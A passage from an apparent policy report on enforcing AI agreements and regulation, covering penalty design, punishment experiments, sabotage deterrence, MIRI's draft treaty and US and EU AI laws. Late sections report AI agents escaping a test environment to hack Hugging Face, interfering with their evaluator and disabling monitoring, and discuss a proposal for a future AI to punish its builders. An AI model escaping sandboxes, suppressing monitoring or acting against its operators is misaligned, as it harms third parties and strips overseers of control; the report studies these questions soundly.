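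An overseer that can only verify compliance would be the least dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that chips which only report on their work give governments little new power to restrict anyone. They also think an agreement based on such chips would probably be more stable, because members who detect a violation could abandon their own restraint at once, without having to break the locks on their chips. For chips that do enforce rules, they suggest a permanent right to run any computation on a sufficiently small group of chips, which no later vote could remove. This right would be hard to build into early versions.

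Algorithmic progress weakens such limits. If efficiency tripled each year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than a tenth of one H100 after five years to stay as strict, and it would then cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable even if it were possible. The members of any such institution would have to choose between watching researchers, watching everyone's computers and letting the limit lapse, so they should decide in advance which of these the overseer may never do.

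## Responding to a violation

A response to a violation has to stop the forbidden work and convince everyone else that they would not gain by cheating. A penalty may do both for minor violations, but for a training run that could give one state a lasting lead, it is useful only if it takes effect before the run succeeds.

### How large a penalty should be

Inspectors make mistakes, so even honest members face some chance of punishment. Cheating raises that chance, and a penalty deters cheating only if its size multiplied by the increase exceeds the gain from cheating.

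Suppose that membership is worth 0.48 to a participant. Following the rules costs 0.20. Secretly breaking them avoids that cost and brings a further 0.35, but hiding the violation costs 0.10. The institution penalises 50 per cent of cheats and, by mistake, 6 per cent of honest members. These values are illustrative, and the unit could be billions of dollars. If the penalty is F, the expected payoffs are:

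- Honest member: 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.06F
- Cheat: 0.48 + 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.50F
- Outsider: 0

The penalty F must be above 1.02 for members to prefer honesty to cheating (0.44F > 0.45), and below 4.67 for them to prefer honest membership to staying outside (0.06F < 0.28). A penalty of 0.8 would leave members better off cheating, and a penalty of 6 would drive honest members away.

| Cheats punished | Honest members punished | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty honest members accept |
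| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 6% | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| 15% | 6% | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.96 | 9.33 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.50 | 1.40 |

In the third and fifth rows, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter cheats is too large for honest members to accept. With these payoffs, a penalty can work only if the institution punishes cheats at least 2.6 times as often as it punishes honest members.

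Requiring a second test before any penalty greatly widens the window of workable penalties. With one test that catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest members, the window runs from 0.53 to 5.6. If two such tests must agree, and they are independent, it runs from 0.56 to 112. The smallest effective penalty hardly changes, but honest members are much less likely to be penalised wrongly.

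No penalty works if cheating is too profitable. In the first row, this happens once the additional gain from cheating exceeds about 1.95, and a lead in superintelligence could be worth far more. Making outsiders worse off would help. If they lost 1 instead of breaking even, honest members would accept a penalty of up to 21.3, and the institution could deter gains of up to about 9.3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that enforcement of an AI agreement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to fairly small deviations. These requirements conflict, because an institution that reacts to small deviations will wrongly accuse honest members more often, which gives them more reason to worry about strong penalties.

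### How long punishment can wait

States that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating by ending their own restraint. In each period, a state receives T if it cheats while the other still shows restraint, R if both show restraint, and P if both race. If a state gives the next period a weight of d compared with this one, permanent mutual restraint is worth R/(1 − d).

If the other side starts to punish L periods after the cheating begins, the cheat gets T for L periods and P in every later one. That is worth [T(1 − dᴸ) + Pdᴸ]/(1 − d). Comparing the two totals gives the condition for restraint to be at least as good:

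dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so dᴸ must be at least one-half for restraint to be worth at least as much as cheating. If d is 0.9, this condition holds for a delay of six periods (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48). Restraint is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-period delay and 30.9 with a seven-period delay.

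The tolerable delay depends heavily on d. It falls to three periods when d is 0.8 and rises to 68 when d is 0.99. A government's d reflects both its patience and its belief about whether the relationship will last. If it sees a 20 per cent chance in each period that someone will win the race outright, its d can't be above 0.8.

The condition assumes that punishment still hurts the cheater when it starts. Suppose instead that a cheater gains a decisive advantage after four periods and then gets 5 in every later period, whatever the others do. Punishment planned to start after six periods would never start. At d = 0.9, cheating is then worth 50 and restraint is worth 30. Cheating is also better at every other value of d, because it yields 5 per period and restraint yields 3. A harsher threat would not help, since nobody could carry it out.

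Detection, decision and action together must therefore take less time than breakout. The following illustrative times, in months, apply to the earlier example in which members had ten months before a forbidden run could start.

| Stage | Trade sanctions | Cutting off rented chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting the violation | 4 | 4 |
| Investigating it | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Deciding what to do | 1 | 1 |
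| Waiting for the response to work | 12 | 0.5 |
| Total | 19.5 | 8 |

Sanctions might eventually ruin the violator's economy, but they would take effect far too late. Cutting off chips would leave two months to spare, but most of that margin would disappear if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of sixfold. Saving a month helps equally at any stage, so the easiest improvement may be to agree in advance what response each finding will trigger.

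Ending one's own restraint is a poor way to punish a violation if racing could cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would harm the punisher too. Members should prefer responses that stop the violator's work without restarting anyone else's.

### Who pays for punishment

Whoever punishes a violation usually loses something by doing so. A country that stops selling chips to a violator loses the sales, and the violator may retaliate. All members benefit from the deterrence, so each would prefer that another member do the punishing. Economists have studied this problem in the laboratory for decades.

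In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole received 1.6. In some rounds, people could then see what the others had contributed and pay to assign them "punishment points", each of which reduced the recipient's earnings by 10 per cent.

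People paid to punish free riders, even in groups that changed every round, and punished the worst ones most. Purely selfish people would never have done this. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of what people had, and in groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of people contributed everything in the final round.

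The rules of this experiment also show why members should share the cost of punishment. If three people contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider gets 44 tokens and the others get 24 each. If all four had contributed everything, each would have had 32. Three punishment points reduce the free rider's earnings to 30.8, which makes free riding slightly worse than contributing. One person would pay 4 tokens to assign all three points, but three people could assign one point each for 1 token apiece.

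In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter again found that cooperation flourished with punishment and broke down without it. They thought anger at free riders was the immediate cause of the punishment. Anger is a less reliable motive for a trade ministry, which has to justify the exports lost to sanctions.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Most people chose the group without sanctions at first, but eventually everyone moved to the other group and cooperated strongly. The original experiment had only 84 participants, but a later repeat with 1,008 people in seven laboratories mostly confirmed the result. This gives some hope that governments wary of a strong agreement might join after seeing it work, though participants could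 switch groups every round, which governments can't do.

Punishment looks less favourable in larger experiments. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. They measured each group's earnings on a scale from 0, what the group would earn if nobody contributed, to 1, what it would earn if everybody contributed everything. In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, because the punishments cost more than the extra cooperation was worth.

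The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. In the more precise second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of its effect was whether people could communicate. Punishment worked in Fehr and Gächter's version, but that doesn't mean it will work in an AI institution.

Some of the damage comes from antisocial punishment, in which free riders punish the people who contribute. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where such punishment is common. It hurt cooperation in the standard game. But in a weakest-link game, where the smallest contribution decided the result for the whole group, sanctions raised contributions substantially and people punished each other less. This is encouraging for AI because several of the worst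 risks also follow the weakest-link rule.

Researchers have also found that societies with more antisocial punishment tend to cooperate less. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that this is only a correlation, so the punishment may cause the low cooperation rather than result from it. Punishment can support harmful rules, as *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes. For example, a coalition could punish a member for breaking a rule that served only the coalition's largest companies.

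Among states, the equivalent of antisocial punishment is retaliation against whoever reported or penalised a violation. When states decide jointly, it is harder to single anyone out. In one experiment, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges made the decisions for the group.

Members can also share the cost through a common fund. Suppose that cutting off a violator costs one chip-making country 10 in lost sales, while the resulting deterrence is worth 3 to each of ten members. The chip-maker would lose 7 by acting alone, so it would probably do nothing. If all ten shared the cost equally, each would pay 1 and gain 3. But members might avoid paying into the fund. In another experiment, such a fund emerged only when people who did not pay into it faced punishment too.

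### Gradual and automatic penalties

Graduated sanctions start small and become harsher if violations are more serious or repeated. Elinor Ostrom found them in many communities that had managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation for generations. They work well when evidence is uncertain, because an honest member that inspectors wrongly accuse loses little the first time.

Suppose, as in the first example, each yearly review leads to a finding against 50 per cent of cheats and 6 per cent of honest members. If the institution imposes a heavy penalty only after two findings in five years, about 81 per cent of persistent cheats would face it, but only 3 per cent of honest members. As with repeated tests, this works only if the mistakes are independent.

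Under graduated sanctions, the heavy penalty can't come before the second year. A state that needs only one successful training run would accept a small fine for the first violation and finish the run before the second finding. Graduated sanctions therefore suit late declarations, missing records and small excesses, but a run that could reach a forbidden capability needs a response that stops it the first time.

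An automatic penalty applies unless members vote to stop it. The 2015 agreement with Iran included one, known as snapback. If a participating government complained of a serious breach, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so an ally of Iran could not use its veto to protect it. Even an automatic penalty needs governments willing to apply it. Britain, France and Germany used the provision in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

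Reversing the vote, so that a penalty applies unless enough members stop it, keeps delay and absence from helping the accused. The trade-off between missing violations and punishing innocent members remains. On the seven-member council described earlier, a rule that applies the penalty unless five members stop it leads to the same errors as one that requires three votes to impose it, provided everyone votes.

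Members could also agree on automatic steps that don't depend on blaming anyone. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs and on what developers must slow or pause when the signs appear. Examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing. A member would violate the agreement only if it failed to slow down.

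This avoids an argument about guilt during the most urgent weeks. But somebody still has to measure the warning signs inside both countries, and a threshold such as "rapid growth" would need a numerical definition. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance is the rational choice.

### MIRI's ladder of responses

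Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets out a full sequence of responses, beginning with a question from one member to another. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues say even five may be too long for AI.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection. The accused state must give inspectors access within 24 hours. Until then, other members can watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave it. This would have helped in Iraq, where a convoy carrying equipment left through the back of a site. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, though the council can change this limit.

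If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft attaches several conditions:

- There is credible evidence that a state or other actor is building superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's rules.
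- The action is necessary and proportionate, and is a last resort.
- Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies and other urgent cases.
- The attacker publicly explains its purpose and its targets, and states when it will stop.
- The attacker does not annex territory or try to change the government.

Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. Most treaties leave all this unwritten, but Scher and colleagues argue that a clear threat deters better and that written conditions make the power harder to abuse.

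The deadlines are a strength, since the formal steps before an inspection could take less than a week. But the articles on disputes and inspections set no deadline for the council's own decisions. The council acts only by consensus, so it could spend months on a case involving the United States, China or a close ally of either.

The conditions on force look weaker than the deadlines. Any member can act without a vote if it judges the evidence credible. AI violations are usually urgent, so the exception for urgent cases could cover almost all of them. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States and China, the members most likely to use force, could each veto a finding against themselves. The safeguards would therefore restrain them much less than they would restrain a small member.

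The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. These cases show that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, but also that force can undermine verification. Inspectors lost access to Iran's key nuclear sites after the 2025 strikes, and UN weapons inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after the 1998 bombing. An attack on a data centre might destroy the chips that members knew about and leave them with no way to look for others.

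### When force would be legal

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence may require states to act before anyone has built it.

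Many governments accept that a state may use force against an attack that is about to happen. A training run is very different from an armed attack, because its owner may have no hostile plans and nobody knows in advance whether the model will be dangerous. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it argued that it was defending itself against a future bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Governments might judge an attack on a superintelligence project differently if most of them believed superintelligence could kill everyone, but that would be a change in how they interpret the law.

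A treaty can't make the change by itself, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and a treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined it. Members could promise each other not to retaliate for a strike, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise and might call the strike an act of war.

Security Council authorisation would be much safer legally. An agreement backed by the United States and China would have the support of two of the five governments with a veto, but Britain, France or Russia could still block authorisation, and any of the five could veto action against itself. Refusing to sell chips, withdrawing cloud services and denying visas raise far fewer legal problems, which is another reason for an institution to make these responses fast.

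### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect rivals to carry out preventive sabotage against any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try.

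Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state damages a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. The nuclear doctrine with a similar name, mutual assured destruction, instead deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

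*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several measures to keep threats of sabotage from leading to war. States would agree on a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, discuss their red lines, and develop ways to verify how each other's data centres are being used. The main red line would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

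In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses roughly what sabotage would take from it, so it might as well continue. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state and continuing costs 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, continuing is worth 10(1 − q) − 1, which is positive only if q is below 90 per cent. If successful sabotage also brought a penalty of 5, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a threat of sabotage needs to be backed by sanctions or some other loss.

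Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a rival continues, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and because a refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would delay a rival, but that is a weaker claim than saying it would deter one.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, argues that AI research without humans could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could choose earlier red lines if a line at recursion turned out to be too late. Nobody has observed such a process, so a cautious designer would choose the earlier lines from the start. But an earlier line covers more ordinary research, and an attack on someone who crosses it is harder to justify.

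Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks the weakest point of deterrence is its reliance on what states can see of each other's AI work. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. They might also miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025. He adds that each side may attack first because it expects the other to do so, and that spying on a rival's progress can look the same as stealing its technology.

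The earlier figures on false alarms support him, since a state that attacked on a first alarm would usually hit an innocent site. Spies may have better evidence than a single test provides, but their opponents are trying to deceive them.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and related criticism, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably identify who had sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that prevention doesn't require anyone to know who did it. Sabotage can indeed work anonymously, but the victim still has to decide whom to blame and may retaliate against the wrong state.

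AI agents make misattribution more likely. Wagman describes a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A government that found such agents in its data centres could easily mistake them for a foreign attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but expect it to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers work without conspicuous data centres. As companies improve their security, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may also stop working, leaving only missiles. They also worry that states would build AI designed to overpower rivals, and that such systems might be more likely to seek power for themselves.

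Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage anyway, so the institution has to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't have to rely on it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that early agreements against secrecy may be critical for any such regime, because without them states could not trust each other to have no hidden projects. Those agreements would also help an ordinary inspectorate.

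Other researchers propose reducing the incentive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

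Resilience and MAIM conflict to some extent. A state whose data centres can survive sabotage has less reason to panic but is also harder to stop if it breaks the rules. One compromise would be to protect the centres that run hospitals, banks and other services and leave those that train frontier models easier to shut down. This would work only if inspectors could confirm that nobody was training such models in the protected centres.

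### Leaving the punishment to a future AI

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim suggests a public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking AI rules should lose more than they gained. No state would have to carry out the punishment. A future superintelligence would probably learn of the agreement from its training data, and if it shared ordinary human values, it might punish, or refuse to reward, the people who had built it in breach of the rules.

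Cheating on the agreement should look unattractive to a developer, because an AI with good values may side with the people the developer cheated, and nobody can trust an AI without good values. Manheim presents the agreement as an addition to other rules, and expects only that it will shift incentives "at least marginally".

How much this threat deters a developer depends on how likely the developer thinks the AI is to carry it out. If the AI would take back 1.5 times what the developer gained by cheating, the developer would be deterred only if it thought the chance of this was above two-thirds. Manheim accepts that an AI might obey its makers and ignore broader promises, though he thinks building such an AI would be self-defeating. Developers who expect to keep control of their AI are the most likely to see a decisive advantage in cheating, and they would also be the least worried by the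 threat.

Under the proposal, AI would also act against its operators if it judged them guilty of treachery. The AI could judge wrongly, and an AI willing to punish its operators would be harder for honest operators to correct. In a safer version, the AI would only refuse to help a developer that had broken an agreement, and would leave any punishment to people.

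## Overseeing companies when some refuse or break the rules

Governments have powers over companies that no treaty body has over a state. They can demand documents, impose fines and ask a court to block a product, and a company has no army or Security Council veto to protect it. But an AI company can still decline voluntary commitments, keep its products out of a strict market, or treat fines as a cost of business. Existing rules differ widely in what happens to a company that does any of these things.

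| Regime | Main duties | Consequence of refusing | Enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Document models, test the largest ones, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible recall of the model | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
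| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General and a new oversight office |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, board review | None stated | None |

The European and Californian rules differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year (an illustrative figure), the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a single violation in California would cost at most $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue.

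### Refusing Europe's code

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

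A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. About two dozen companies had signed it by that August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

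A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. Signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, while other companies have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and it may treat a signatory's commitments as a reason to lower a fine. This seems a sensible way to handle a refusal like Meta's, because it lets a company use a better method if it has one and puts more scrutiny on a company that is only stalling.

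The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company for withholding information. These powers are only four months old, so the best guide to how long enforcement might take is the Commission's record under a similar law, the Digital Services Act. It opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 36-fold in two years.

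The Act has the least power over developers that do no business in Europe. A Chinese company can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and the Commission will struggle to collect a fine if the company has no European staff or revenue. A developer can also choose to keep its models out of the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. That protected Europeans from misuse of those products, but it would not protect them from a catastrophe that began in a data centre in the United States.

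### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on its own reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially misleading statements about any of this.

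Under SB 53, the developer decides what its framework contains. The state can penalise a company for breaking its promises, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company that wants weaker safeguards, perhaps because a rival has weakened its own, can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore works best against companies that break their own commitments and does much less about companies that openly set low standards.

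The compute threshold creates another gap. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan, so those models may fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. The European threshold is ten times lower.

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty for breaches of these duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The emergency office and the Attorney General must start publishing annual reports in 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Until then, the public will learn little about how the law is working.

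New York copied much of this. The main differences, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, large ones must disclose their main owners, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The power to write rules may be the most useful of these, because the office could close a gap without waiting for the legislature. The penalties are considerably smaller than in the act as first signed, which allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed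 rules can.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, but it makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen this checking, including its capacity to evaluate models and its access to information about serious incidents.

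### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them again, and have independent board members oversee everyone involved.

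As written, the voluntary AI safety pact covers more of a company's internal organisation than SB 53 does, but Trump called it only "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the text mentions no repercussions, and that companies apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Six companies signed the pact, and it places no obligations on others, such as Amazon.

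The White House said on 3 December that by the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing controls, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee review by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December target by signing a contract and publishing a plan.

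The signatories disagree about what they have agreed to. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The Accord could still acquire some legal force indirectly, because a state could sue a company for deceiving the public if it falsely announced that it had met the commitments. California now accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public, among other things.

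### Enforcement after the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Even under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report could have been filed after the attack was over.

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute defines four kinds of critical incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside tests meant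 to provoke this and only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The intruders reached five customer datasets, a serious breach by ordinary standards but far below the first three definitions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says Governor Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November, using older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, which includes misleading the public. Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it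 had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His complaint has some force, since Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident. If the company that discloses most is the first to be sued, the others may disclose less.

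No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but the case already illustrates some benefits and drawbacks of enforcement after harm. General laws can cover conduct that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote a more specific law. Investigators with a subpoena may also learn more than the public does, and if Bonta's figures are right, they learned of about three times as many incidents in this case. But the lawsuit came nearly four months after OpenAI announced the attack, and a judgment could take years.

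The size of the fixed penalties depends on what counts as a violation, which Californian courts decide case by case. At $2,500 per violation, the total would be about $265,000 if each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents counted as one violation by each defendant. But courts have sometimes counted each affected customer as a violation, and with a million customers the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A company can't plan around a penalty this uncertain. The uncertainty may make it more cautious, but gives it little idea of what to do differently. The court orders Bonta is asking for would be much clearer.

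A later disclosure may fit SB 53 better. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That resembles the deception in the fourth definition, though a prosecutor would have to show that the agents actually deceived the company and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

### Employees who raise the alarm

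Outsiders often depend on a company's own staff to learn about a problem in time. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how hard it is to judge whether outsiders can rely on staff in this way. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts of the dismissal.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.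 In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both sides could be partly right. A company has to protect its secrets even from well-meaning staff, and an employee can break a policy for a good reason. Outsiders who haven't seen the evidence from the investigation can't tell how serious the breach was, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who shared equally sensitive material for a commercial purpose. OpenAI both investigated and decided the case, so its finding can't settle a dispute about its own motives.

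The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. In the earlier example, 287 people each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, which gave a 94 per cent chance of at least one report. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 0.2 per cent (again illustrative), the chance of at least one report would fall to 44 per cent. The *New York Times* had also reported in September that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees who expect managers to ignore a warning have less reason to risk giving one.

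SB 53 would help in some cases. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections don't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so Korbak's conversations would probably not be protected even if everything he says is accurate.

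The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would be left out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), an employee who wins can get a court order and lawyers' fees but no damages. That might seem inadequate to someone who has spent two years out of work.

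Lawmakers could close much of the gap by adding approved outside evaluators to the list of protected recipients. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and a neutral reviewer from outside the company could examine any dismissal that followed a conversation with them. OpenAI could still fire someone who leaked valuable code, but it would have to show the reviewer its evidence.

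### Who chooses the auditor

Under the Accord, a company hires the people who check it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when someone else does the hiring. They ran the experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator, which already required certain factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

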